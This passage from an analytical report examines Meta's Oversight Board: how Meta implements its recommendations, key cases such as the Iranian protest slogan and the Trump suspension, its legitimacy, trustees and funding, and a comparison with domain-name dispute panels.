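| Jahangir, March 2026 | Meta has agreed to implement or is assessing feasibility | 80% of 326 |

The 74 and 75 per cent figures appeared within months of each other. The Board most likely used the same broad count both times and left out the qualifications in the second report. On that count, the staff's figures for December 2023 come to 79 per cent, nearly three times the share for which the staff had evidence.

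The lower figures probably understate what Meta has done. The staff set a high standard of proof, and Meta often withheld the data they needed or had never collected it. Changes to enforcement, unlike changes to the public rules, leave no public trace. The count is also old, and the Board may have obtained more evidence since. Still, in December 2023 Meta claimed to have carried out, or to be already doing, another 19 per cent of the recommendations without publishing anything to show it.

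Meta judges whether a recommendation is complete by its own response rather than the Board's request. Meta (2021) defined "complete" as full or partial implementation "in line with our response", and it still uses that definition. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, some covering several recommendations. Meta lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as closed.

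Several of the completed items fail the Board's test. Meta replaced CrowdTangle, its tool that let outsiders search public posts, with the Content Library. The Board asked Meta to admit CrowdTangle's former users within three weeks of their applying, and to share a list of those users so that it could check. Meta improved the application process, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the item complete. The Board also asked for a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers found the new tool adequate for their work. Meta cited its log of product changes and marked that item complete too.

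Meta's documents are not always consistent either. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to move its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" from the bullying policy to the policy on sexual exploitation. Meta left the ban where it was but clarified that the exploitation policy covers AI-generated images. The appendix records the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. Meta's table, which it updated about three months later, lists it as "No further action".

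The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes a separate system, in which the Board rates both Meta's reply to a recommendation and the result. A reply is "comprehensive" if it addresses the whole recommendation, gives a timeline and commits to action. Even a refusal can be rated comprehensive, as Meta's was when the Board asked it to publish its list of dangerous organisations. The Board also sometimes rates results more favourably than Meta does. For example, Meta described its guidance on discussing dangerous organisations as partial implementation, but the Board recorded it as implemented.

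Some recommendations have progressed because of legal requirements. After the ruling on Donald Trump's suspension, the Board asked Meta to report its account restrictions by region and country, with reasons. Meta marked this complete based on the reports it publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act, which break the figures down by member state, but users outside the EU did not get equivalent reports.

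### Counting posts with an Iranian slogan

A recommendation can be completed without changing much for users. The Board's best-documented attempt to measure an effect concerns "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan from the Iranian protests of 2022 against the country's supreme leader. It literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters commonly use it to mean "down with Khamenei". In July 2022 a Facebook user posted the slogan with a cartoon in which Khamenei's beard became a fist holding a chained, blindfolded woman. Meta removed the post as a threat.

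In January 2023 the Board overturned the removal. It said Meta could have allowed such posts as newsworthy but had used that exception only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022. It asked Meta to tell reviewers that the slogan was acceptable in the context of the protests, and to cancel penalties for posts it had wrongly removed. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* records that the company accepted the point about the slogan and allowed it from the day of its announcement.

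The five-year review credits this change with a 29 per cent increase in Instagram posts containing the slogan, across "the same pages, groups and accounts", but does not give the period. Shiffman and colleagues give both the period and the method. In October 2022, before the ruling, a consultancy called Memetica used CrowdTangle to collect public posts with the slogan from 17 July to 17 October. After Meta had changed its guidance, the Board's staff searched the same three months again and treated any post that appeared only in the second search as one that Meta had restored. The study therefore counted old posts that came back, and it cannot show whether Iranians used the slogan more freely afterwards.

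On Instagram, the first search found only 94 posts from 41 accounts, and the second found 102 posts from 43. Ten accounts, with one post each, had disappeared by the second search, and the staff left them out because the owners might have deleted the posts themselves. That leaves 84 posts before and 102 after, a rise of 21 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the ten are included. The paper gives "nearly 30 percent" without showing the calculation, and neither comparison produces that figure.

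The staff then compared the two counts account by account with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases by more than chance would explain. The increase on Instagram was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002), but the comparison left out accounts whose posts had vanished, which biased it towards an increase. The staff found no significant change on Facebook, where the disputed post had appeared.

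The paper acknowledges most of these limits. CrowdTangle covered only public pages, groups and accounts, and the staff could not be sure that Meta had restored any particular post. The staff used it because Meta had not disclosed how many posts it restored or how many accounts were affected, as the Board had asked. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) now cites the Board's count to show the effect of Meta's own work. Meta probably restored some posts. The staff identified 18 such posts on Instagram, which had drawn 111,000 interactions in total.

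Most other evidence of impact comes from figures that Meta chose to share. After the breast cancer ruling, Meta improved the software that reads text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would otherwise have removed. Meta did not disclose how many breast cancer posts it removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem this fixed. After other recommendations, Meta let users explain their posts when they appeal. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals over hate speech removals, and 80 per cent of those users added an explanation. This shows that people wanted to be heard, but not that their explanations made reviewers' decisions more accurate.

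The Board meant its guidance on the Iranian slogan as a stopgap until Meta revised its general rule on threats. That rule proved much harder to deal with than one slogan in one country, and three years after the ruling Meta reported that it was still evaluating its approach to "calls for death".

### Public rules and internal guidance

Meta can also act on a recommendation by changing only the guidance that its reviewers follow. Arabic speakers use the word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", in many senses, and Meta told the Board that it had removed more posts over this word than over any other. Meta treated any use of the word about a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop doing this and to remove such posts only if they showed a sign of violence, such as a weapon, or broke another rule.

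Meta agreed and changed its internal guidance. The Board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. But at the end of 2025 Meta was still working on the public version, so users could not learn the new rule from the Community Standards. Meta treated its rule on forced marriage similarly. The Board recommended that the public policy state that forced marriage includes child marriage, and Meta reported this as fully implemented after describing changes to its internal guidance.

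This is a serious defect in a precedent system. A ruling may lead Meta to change its instructions to reviewers, but users and later panels cannot see the change in the published rules. This also means Meta fails the Board's legality requirement, even when the new instruction is an improvement.

In two cases from August 2026, by contrast, the internal guidance was stricter than users could have expected. NDTV Profit reports that one was a Facebook video, posted by an Indian news organisation, of a woman on a bus confronting a man who had allegedly tried to grope her. The other was an Instagram video from Brazil of a man holding his genitals through his clothes while sitting next to a woman on a bus. Both captions drew attention to the harassment of women on public transport. Meta removed the videos as sexual exploitation, then restored them with age limits and warning screens after the Board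 intervened.

The Board ruled that both removals were wrong. Meta's sexual exploitation policy had an exception for posts that raise awareness of non-consensual touching, and the Board advised extending it to other forms of sexual violence. It also found that the internal guidance on "creepshots", images of people taken without their knowledge or consent, seemed to require reviewers to remove some depictions of public masturbation even from posts condemning it. A woman who filmed a man harassing her could therefore follow the public rules and still have her video removed under guidance she had never seen.

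Meta had also excluded the restored videos from recommendations, as it does with other sensitive material. The Board objected that this would keep campaigners from reaching the public, and asked Meta to separate warning screens from limits on distribution. The Board can only advise on this point.

### The penalty Facebook had not written down

The Board's most famous ruling addressed a gap in Facebook's rules. On 6 January 2021, while his supporters were attacking the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and a written message that praised them. Facebook removed both and the next day suspended his accounts indefinitely. Two weeks later the company asked the Board to review the suspension.

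In May the Board agreed that Trump's posts had broken the rules and that Facebook had been right to act. But the company's rules provided for removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed time, or disabling it permanently. Facebook had instead suspended Trump indefinitely, with no criteria for ending the suspension. The Board held that Facebook could not invent a penalty for one user and gave it six months to choose a proportionate one under rules that applied to other users as well. Facebook had hoped the Board would decide whether Trump could return. The Board refused, saying that Facebook could not impose a vague penalty and then leave the Board to deal with it.

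A minority of members wanted to go further and set minimum conditions for a return, including that a suspended user admit the wrongdoing and promise to follow the rules. The majority acted more like a court that sends a case back to an official who has acted without legal authority, requiring a lawful decision but not making it for the official.

In June 2021 Facebook published a scale of penalties for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest, running from one month to two years, and gave Trump the maximum, counted from January. In criminal law this would be improper, because the penalty was set after the offence. But the Board had practically invited it, and a retroactive rule for all public figures was better than an open-ended punishment for one man. Meta announced his return in January 2023. The Board had also recommended a policy for crises, and in August 2022 Meta adopted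 its Crisis Policy Protocol, which sets out when the company should step up moderation during war or unrest.

This is probably the clearest example of a ruling producing a written rule, and it depended on unusual conditions. Because Facebook had referred the suspension to the Board, the Board's order on the penalty was binding. In 2023, the Board ruled that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents in a video. Meta had to remove the video, but the Board could only recommend suspending him, and Meta declined. The Board also advised Meta to state publicly that posts directly inciting violence cannot qualify as newsworthy. Meta accepted this recommendation in full but was still working on the wording more than two years later.

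### Hate speech rules after January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy the Hateful Conduct policy. Among other changes, Meta now expressly allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate about "transgenderism" and homosexuality. Meta had not asked the Board for an opinion first, and the charter did not require it to.

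The change showed how little protection the Board's case law has against Meta. In most democracies a legislature can reverse a court's interpretation of a statute by amending the statute, but reversing its interpretation of a constitution is much harder. The Board's nearest equivalent to a constitution is the set of human rights norms it applies, which Meta accepted voluntarily. After Meta rewrites a rule, the Board can still test individual posts against those norms, but it cannot strike out the new rule.

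On 23 April 2025 the Board published its first rulings under the new text, and criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. The most contested ruling concerned two American videos, one of a woman confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom and the other of a transgender girl winning a race. The majority upheld Meta's decision to leave both up. It found the posts provocative and offensive to many people, but thought they concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. A minority would have removed them because of the harm to transgender people. The Board divided again over posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag, which the majority also left up. It overturned Meta's decision to leave up three posts supporting the anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024.

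These results are mixed for a reader who expected the Board to defend the old rules. The majority in the videos case did not need the looser text, because it based its reasoning about public debate and imminent harm on the human rights test. The Board addressed the rewriting itself, which had already taken effect, through recommendations. It asked Meta to examine how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in the global majority regions (broadly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), to reduce the risks it found, and to report every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy.

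Meta replied to 17 recommendations on 20 June. In its table of June 2026, almost a year later, it listed three as accepted in full, one as accepted in part, one as refused and 12 as still under assessment, including all three human rights reviews and the request about "transgenderism".

Under Meta's internal guidance, reviewers presume that an attack on a group refers to only a minority of its members, unless the post clearly means more. The Board asked Meta to reverse this presumption, so that the most serious attacks would break the rules unless they clearly referred to less than half the group, but Meta refused. In the councillor case of September 2026, Meta read the faked sentence much as the existing presumption requires, as a claim about only some refugees. The order to remove that video did not change the guidance, so a reviewer who sees a similar sentence will probably still start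 from the same presumption.

### Questions that Meta chooses to ask

Policy advisory opinions let the Board examine a whole policy before Meta settles it, or at least while Meta is still willing to discuss it. This avoids some of the problems of building rules from single posts, but the Board can issue these opinions only when Meta asks, and Meta frames the question.

The Oversight Board's opinion on cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for important accounts, shows what such opinions can achieve. The Board questioned Meta about the programme after a whistleblower revealed it. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. The Board found that important users' posts could stay up for days or longer while they awaited extra review, even when Meta had already identified them as breaking its rules. It made 32 recommendations in 2022. Meta reported that,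 for 90 per cent of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, it had cut the time to a final decision by 96 per cent compared with the previous six months. It was still preparing the regular public statistics on cross-check that the Board had requested.

In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise Meta on Community Notes, the programme that replaced professional fact-checking in the United States. Users write notes on posts they find misleading, and Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Meta planned to extend the programme worldwide and asked which factors should lead it to leave a country out, but not whether it should have replaced fact-checkers.

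The Board published its opinion on 26 March 2026. As Jahangir describes it, the Board advised against introducing notes, or urged great caution, in repressive states, in countries at war or approaching major elections, and in places with a history of organised disinformation, but it did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. It also warned that the software may misjudge who disagrees with whom. The software looks for whichever division best explains how people rate notes. In a country where that division is support for rival football clubs, a note could pass the test because fans of both clubs liked it, even if everyone who rated it held the same political views.

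The Board went somewhat beyond the question and doubted that notes could be Meta's main answer to misinformation, because too few appear, they often appear late, and they depend on contributors having reliable information. Research on X, which uses a similar system, found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has usually reached 80 per cent of its audience. A published note does not affect a post's distribution or its author's earnings, or count as a strike against the account.

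Meta's chief information security officer said that 900 notes were published in the United States in the new programme's first six months. Over a similar period, Meta put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents the people whose work Meta would be replacing, called the difference a "systemic failure". The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Meta's software copies a single fact-check onto many matching posts, whereas the 900 are individual notes. Even after a large correction for this, there would be far fewer notes than labels.

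Meta replied on 5 June 2026, 71 days after the opinion, that it would partly implement the Board's guidance on weighing these factors. It therefore accepted the overall aim but kept the power to decide which countries are too dangerous for Community Notes.

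## Whether the rulings are legitimate

Meta can refuse the Board's advice and rewrite any rule the Board has interpreted, so the Board's influence depends on people thinking that its rulings deserve respect. Writers on the Board use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people accept its authority, and in the normative sense if they have good grounds to accept it. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as when people accept a sham tribunal or reject a fair one.

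An institution's rulings may be legitimate because the people governed consent to its authority or are represented in it, because those who decide are independent and expert, because the procedure is fair, or because the reasons and results are good. A national court can be weak on several of these grounds because a constitution gives it authority. The Board has only the authority that Meta gave it, so the other grounds matter more.

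### How the Board won acceptance

Early critics called the Board toothless, a folly and a sham. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, describes how quickly that changed. Newspapers began to report the Board's rulings much as they report court judgments. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, added the rulings to their collections of administrative decisions. The Israeli Supreme Court cited the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers, and the UN's human rights commissioner noted its work with approval. The American Civil Liberties Union, members of Congress and London's Metropolitan Police have all sent it comments.

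This acceptance comes from lawyers, officials, journalists and campaigners. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, from December 2025, guesses that most users of Facebook and Instagram have little or no idea that the Board exists. If so, most people whose speech it governs neither accept nor reject it.

The Oversight Board's standing among specialists also fell after Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the Global Coalition for Tech Justice called on the board's members to resign, and that members of Congress thought Meta's conduct had "rendered toothless" a body once praised for accountability.

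The comparison with a supreme court helped the Board at the start. The Board adopted many features of a court, such as docket numbers and precedents. These encourage readers to respect a ruling as they would a court judgment, although no law requires Meta to obey it. In the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), Meta states only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts.

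Court-like forms have also restrained the Board. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza told Platformer that he had never liked the analogy with a court, because it pushed the Board to stay aloof and to comment on Meta's conduct only when a case raised it. In 2025 the press reported that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company expected to earn billions of dollars from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this reporting. The Board did not respond to the reports, and Carozza agreed that the Board had room to speak more generally. In October 2026 the co-chairs issued a statement about No Kings and the Brazilian election that no case had prompted, which a court would avoid doing.

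### Consent and representation

Facebook consulted the public about the Board from late 2018 to the middle of 2019, through meetings around the world and an online survey, but its users never voted on it. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) goes through the final charter topic by topic, giving the original draft, the comments received and the company's reasons for its choice. The consultation seems to have affected at least one important point, the charter's reference to human rights norms, which advocates had asked for. But Facebook asked the questions and made every decision, so the consultation is a much weaker basis for legitimacy than consent.

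In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, Helfer and Land defend the Board against this objection by comparing it with international human rights tribunals. Those tribunals also depend on the consent of the governments they judge, face far more complaints than they can hear, and need continuing support from the bodies that created them. Some still acquired real authority over several decades, partly by making narrow binding rulings and giving wider advice that governments were free to refuse. Helfer and Land therefore count the Board's limited powers as a strength, because a company that has little to fear from each ruling is more likely to let the Board's role grow. Meta widened that role in April 2021, when it let users appeal against its decisions to leave posts up, and again in October 2022, when the Board gained the power to order warning screens.

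The comparison explains how a weak body can survive, but it is less helpful on consent. A human rights court usually has many member states and can survive losing one. The Board in effect has one member, Meta, which is also the only defendant. Many governments can claim to have consented on behalf of the citizens who elected them, but Meta's users did not choose its management. The Board's jurisdiction rests on Meta's consent, and users had at most a chance to comment.

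The Board is also not very representative. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) lists 20 members as of July 2026, with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds. The bylaws require members from each of seven world regions and allow up to six months to fill a gap. This gives the Board some knowledge of each region, but members do not answer to anyone there, and any 20 people would struggle to speak for billions. People without a Facebook or Instagram account cannot appeal, even when a post is about them.

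The public comments do give outsiders a voice. Klonick told Platformer that before the Board existed, governments and campaign groups needed to know someone at the company to be heard. Now they can make their case in one place and in public. Douek, a much harsher critic, also lists this among the Board's achievements. But commenters have no vote, and the ruling in the account-ban case left their main question open.

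### Who appoints whom

The Board's independence depends first on how people join and leave it. Facebook and the first co-chairs recruited the original members together. The Oversight Board's bylaws now leave the search to a committee of members. The whole Board votes on each candidate, and the trustees, who manage the company that runs the Board, formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and their terms renew automatically if they have met their contractual duties. A member can be removed only if they breach the code of conduct, two-thirds of the other members vote for removal, and the trustees approve. Meta, like the public, can suggest candidates, but it cannot vote on them or dismiss a member for an unwelcome ruling.

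Meta has much more control over the trustees. There are six, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The Oversight Board's trust agreement allows Meta to appoint them and choose their chair. Their first term is two years, and they can then serve any number of three-year terms. Meta may direct any of them to resign, "with or without cause", during the last six months of a term and during at least the first six months of a renewed term. A trustee is therefore safe from dismissal for at most two years of each renewed term.

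Meta's power over the trustees matters because the trustees control the release of money from the trust and serve with the co-chairs as managers of the company that employs the staff. The managers can refuse to appoint a co-chair the Board has chosen, and can remove a sitting co-chair without a vote of the members. Meta could in principle change the trustees over a few years and so influence who leads the Board. But the trustees are legally required to act for the purpose of the trust, and the agreement describes protecting the members' independent judgment as a "vital role" of theirs. There is no public sign that Meta has used its power over trustees to affect a ruling, though a trustee would know that the power exists.

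Amending the Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board. Meta therefore can't narrow the charter alone, but it can block any attempt to widen it. The trustees and Meta can amend the trust agreement without the Board. If the documents conflict, the trust agreement and the agreement that governs the Board's operating company both outrank the charter.

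In January 2020, Facebook told reporters that the Board would be able to amend its bylaws "without input from Facebook" (*Oversight Board for Content Decisions*, 2020). But the current bylaws give Meta a say over the list of what users may appeal, which is one of the most important limits on the Board's work.

The members' behaviour is better evidence of their independence than the documents are. They overturned Meta in about three-quarters of the early decisions and have criticised it openly, including over the January 2025 changes. Douek concludes that the Board has achieved "meaningful independence from Meta". The reversal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Board chooses its cases.

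More recently, a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, argued that the Board was becoming more permissive towards harmful or discriminatory speech just as Meta was, and that this raised questions about its independence. The timing is suggestive, but the Board may have had its own reasons. The majority that left up the two videos about transgender people relied on the human rights test, which Meta had not changed, and a minority disagreed openly. The Board's anonymous votes make it harder to tell whether Meta's shift influenced the rulings.

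### The money

In 2022 Meta committed $150 million on top of its original $130 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to a report carried by CNA. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta has no duty to add more, and the bylaws let it base future funding on the trust's annual reports on how well the Board is working.

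In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and staff were preparing for another round of layoffs. One option under discussion was a break with Meta, in which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions. This weakens the Board less visibly than budget cuts do, because only Meta can bring it a case about a banned account or ask it for a policy advisory opinion.

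A month later Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, announced a "top-up" that would secure operations through 2028, and said that Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases. He did not give the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* cites Reuters for the figure. That is less than half the minimum Meta had pledged for a single year in 2024. It does not show the Board's annual budget, because the size of the trust's reserves is not public. The new money also lasts only through 2028, after which, according to the April report, Meta might stop paying.

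Klonick told Platformer that the arrangement limits members' "willingness to push back", because many of them receive "a very nice paycheck" that they would rather keep. She knows the institution well, but her claim is hard to test. A member who wanted to protect the money might soften a public statement, choose a less awkward case or leave out a recommendation, and none of these would leave evidence. The narrowness of most rulings could reflect such caution, but it could equally reflect the habits of lawyers who think they are running a court.

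Helfer and Land treat dependence on a creator's money as another problem the Board shares with human rights tribunals, and describe the Board as perpetual in theory but limited in time in practice. The Board has more to lose by offending a funder than a tribunal with dozens of them, because it has only one. Funding from more platforms would reduce this dependence, and the trust's stated purpose already extends to "one or more online platforms". But the Oversight Board acknowledged in its five-year review that no other platform had set up similar oversight or joined its own. Quartz (2026) reports that working for other companies would require changes to the governing documents, and that Meta has not acted on them.

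### A right to procedure

The best early argument for the Board was Klonick's, made in 2020, that it mattered because it created a user's right to procedure. Users could take a complaint to people who did not work for the company and, if the Board chose the case, receive a public answer with reasons. She argued that for this right to be real, the Board would have to involve users and be independent in its jurisdiction, its thinking and its finances.

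She did not assume that Facebook acted out of goodwill. The Board might improve the company's image, take the blame for unpopular decisions and help to ward off regulation. Users who trust a platform also stay on it and see its advertisements. These motives do not by themselves make a tribunal illegitimate, since a company that benefits from being trusted has some reason to behave well. But they make the arrangement fragile, because the benefit can disappear. In late 2025 Klonick told Platformer that Zuckerberg had once thought the Board was both right and in his interest, at a time when technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators.

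An obvious objection is that the Board decides so few of the appeals it receives that the right to appeal gives users only a small chance of a ruling. Dawn (2025) quotes Penfrat, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, as saying that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and have the power to change how Meta's platforms work. Speed matters because a post that incites violence can do most of its harm in a few days, while a ruling may take most of a year.

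Some of the Board's recommendations answer part of this objection by improving the procedure for users whose cases the Board never hears. Meta agreed to tell people which rule their post had broken, and it lets them explain a post when they appeal. These changes are modest, but people used to get neither an explanation nor a chance to respond. Klonick's argument has held up best on this point.

When the Oversight Board hears a case, Meta explains its decision to the panel, but the Board's bylaws provide for Meta to share that explanation with the user only "in the future, once technically feasible". Until then, the user can't answer Meta's argument before the panel rules. This is a serious gap, because answering the other side is among the most basic things a fair hearing allows. It is hard to see what the technical difficulty could be, since the Board publishes a summary of Meta's argument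 in every full ruling.

### Expertise and reasons

The members' expertise is one of the Board's firmer claims to legitimacy. They come from law, journalism, human rights work and technology regulation, among other fields. In 2025 Klonick still thought the rulings more thoughtful and rigorous than she had expected. Expertise is a good reason to accept a ruling on a question that experts can answer, such as what a slogan means in Iran. It is a weaker reason when the members are deciding how much harm a society should tolerate for the sake of free speech, which is the kind of question that split them over the councillor's video.

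On such questions the Board has to persuade people with its reasons, and Douek thinks this is where it has failed most seriously. Free speech principles were mostly developed to restrain governments, and somebody needs to work out how they change when a company restricts speech. The Board has the cases, experts and money to do this. But in her view it has mostly adopted the vocabulary of international human rights law and applied it shallowly, without explaining the understanding of free speech behind its rulings. Users therefore can't predict the next ruling, and people who dislike a ruling don't get a justification they might accept even while disagreeing.

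Helfer and Land expect the law to become clearer as decisions accumulate, and they note that other human rights bodies already cite some of the Board's work with approval. The manipulated-media cases, most of which came after Douek's article, partly support that expectation. But the later panels did little to explain why a faked video that deceives the public by falsely accusing someone of a serious crime warrants a label and not removal. That question had divided the members in the Biden case.

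Douek also criticises the Board's rulings for avoiding the hardest questions. The best-known example is the Trump case, where the Board sent the question of his return back to Facebook. That looks like evasion by a body set up to have the last word, and it prolonged the argument by two years. It can also be defended, because it led Facebook to write penalties that applied to other public figures, which probably did more for everyone else than a definite answer about Trump would have. The defence is weaker if panels always send the difficult part back, because the company under review then makes the decisions that matter.

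### Results and the pull of acceptance

A body with doubtful origins might still be legitimate if it does good. The Board has probably done the most good outside the United States. The usual examples are its work on the slogan from the Iranian protests and the Arabic word "shaheed", and the review of posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Carozza told Platformer that the Board was especially valuable in the global South. Platformer's more pessimistic interpretation is that the Board does the most where Meta's leadership is least concerned.

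Douek objects that the Board counts the wrong things. It records whether Meta carried out a recommendation, but has little information on whether people are safer or freer to speak as a result. The staff tried to do better by counting restored posts with the Iranian slogan, but judging the results fairly would require Meta's figures on wrongful removals and on harmful content left up, by country and language.

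She argues more broadly that the Board won acceptance partly through these failings, by leaving the difficult work undone. An institution that needs to be accepted has reason to avoid answers that make enemies, to produce figures that look like progress, and to follow forms that people already respect. Outsiders then respond with attention and comments, which it can present as proof of success. She concludes that calling for "more legitimate" moderation does too little to specify what the institution ought to achieve.

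A good reply is that a body that cannot enforce anything needs acceptance to have any effect, and bolder rulings might have achieved less if Meta had been indifferent to them. Helfer and Land accept that this strategy has dangers. Meta may advertise its support for the Board to escape stricter regulation, and governments may misuse doctrines written for a company to weaken people's protections against the state. The events of 2025 and 2026 count against relying on acceptance alone. Despite several years of respectful coverage of the Board, Meta changed its rules without asking the Board and considered ending its funding. Klonick, asked to grade the Board, gave it a reluctant C but said she would still have started it.

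### What users say they accept

Experiments can test one part of this dispute, which is what makes people accept a decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each described at random as the work of paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They then compared each person's ratings across the processes. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best because they were the most democratic option. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it.

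The result is encouraging for an expert board, with two reservations. First, participants reacted to a description of a process and did not have to consider who pays the experts or who can replace their trustees. Second, the Board deliberately chooses cases with strong arguments on both sides. If agreement with the outcome matters most, the Board will keep disappointing a large share of its audience however good its process is, and a board could get higher ratings by choosing easy cases.

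Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, has long argued that people obey the police and the courts more readily when they think they have been treated fairly, even if they lose. In *Social Media Governance* (2021), he and his colleagues applied the idea to Facebook users who had broken the company's rules. Those who thought the process had been fair were less likely to break the rules again. This fits Klonick's emphasis on procedure and suggests that explaining a removal is worthwhile. It does not prove that fair treatment caused the better behaviour, since people inclined to follow rules may also be inclined to think well of those who enforce them.

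Both studies measure acceptance, and neither could show that a decision deserved it. A company could raise its fairness ratings by sending politer notices and adding a comment box, while removing just as many posts by mistake. Low ratings would not prove a tribunal wrong either, because people who lose a case may think a correct ruling unfair. The experiments can show designers which features users will notice. Users are unlikely to notice the terms on which Meta may dismiss a trustee, although those terms bear more directly on whether the Board deserves to be trusted.

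## Other bodies that decide online disputes by published cases

The Oversight Board issues a few dozen full rulings a year, keeps its members' votes secret and depends on one company's money. Its record alone cannot show which of these features helps or harms the consistency of its rules. Other bodies with different arrangements have also judged online disputes case by case, some for longer or in far larger numbers. They include the panels that decide who may keep a domain name, a dispute body certified under European law, Wikipedia's elected arbitrators, and the players of an online game.

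### Domain names

A domain name such as example.com goes to whoever registers it first, so in the 1990s speculators could register a company's trademark as a domain name and offer to sell it to the company. In 1999 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, proposed a remedy. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that oversees the domain name system, adopted it as the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). Anyone who registers a .com name accepts the policy as part of the contract.

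A trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The owner files with one of five ICANN-approved providers, of which WIPO is the largest. The holder has 20 days to reply. The provider then appoints one panelist, or three if either side asks, and the panel has 14 days to decide whether the holder keeps the name. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar, the company that sold the name, waits ten business days in case the holder goes to court and then transfers or cancels it. The decision can therefore be carried out without the loser's cooperation, while the Board relies on Meta to carry out its decisions.

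*Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis et al., 2026) reports 116,341 disputes between December 1999 and August 2024. WIPO handled 70,112 of them and the American provider Forum 38,314. WIPO received more than 6,200 domain name cases in 2025, its busiest year, including some under the separate policies of national domains such as .mx. At about 17 a day, WIPO receives as many cases in two days as the Board decided by standard or expedited ruling in all of 2024.

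ICANN requires the providers that handle disputes under its domain name policy, the UDRP, to publish their panels' decisions. CircleID's *Emergence and Consolidation of a Jurisprudence of Domain Names* (2018) credits the case law largely to this requirement, because people who can search past decisions start to rely on them, and each decision that relies on earlier ones adds to the case law. Levine's *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built* quotes a 2012 panel that called the thousands of past cases "a workable body" of precedent. The same panel sanctioned the complainant for reverse domain name hijacking, which means using the policy in bad faith to take a name from its rightful holder.

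These decisions do not formally bind later panels, but WIPO says panels strive for consistency with earlier decisions, often by pointing to similar or distinguishing facts. In practice, this is close to the weight that the Board's charter gives its own rulings. A complaint fails unless the owner proves all three elements, so a panel could stop once it finds one missing. WIPO notes that some panels still rule on the others to guide future parties and panels. Those extra findings are remarks in passing, like the Biden panel's advice on labels.

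WIPO also publishes a digest of panel decisions, called the Overview. WIPO staff read new decisions, pick out recurring questions and write down the view on which panels agree, citing the cases. Where panels disagree, the staff have set out the competing views. WIPO's *Keeping track of domain name jurisprudence* dates the first edition to 2005 and the second to 2011. The first edition cited a little over 100 decisions by some 80 panelists, and the current version, 3.1, cites more than 1,400 by nearly 300. WIPO discusses the contents with panelists at meetings in Geneva. The Overview doesn't bind panels either, but according to WIPO nearly every complaint and decision cites it.

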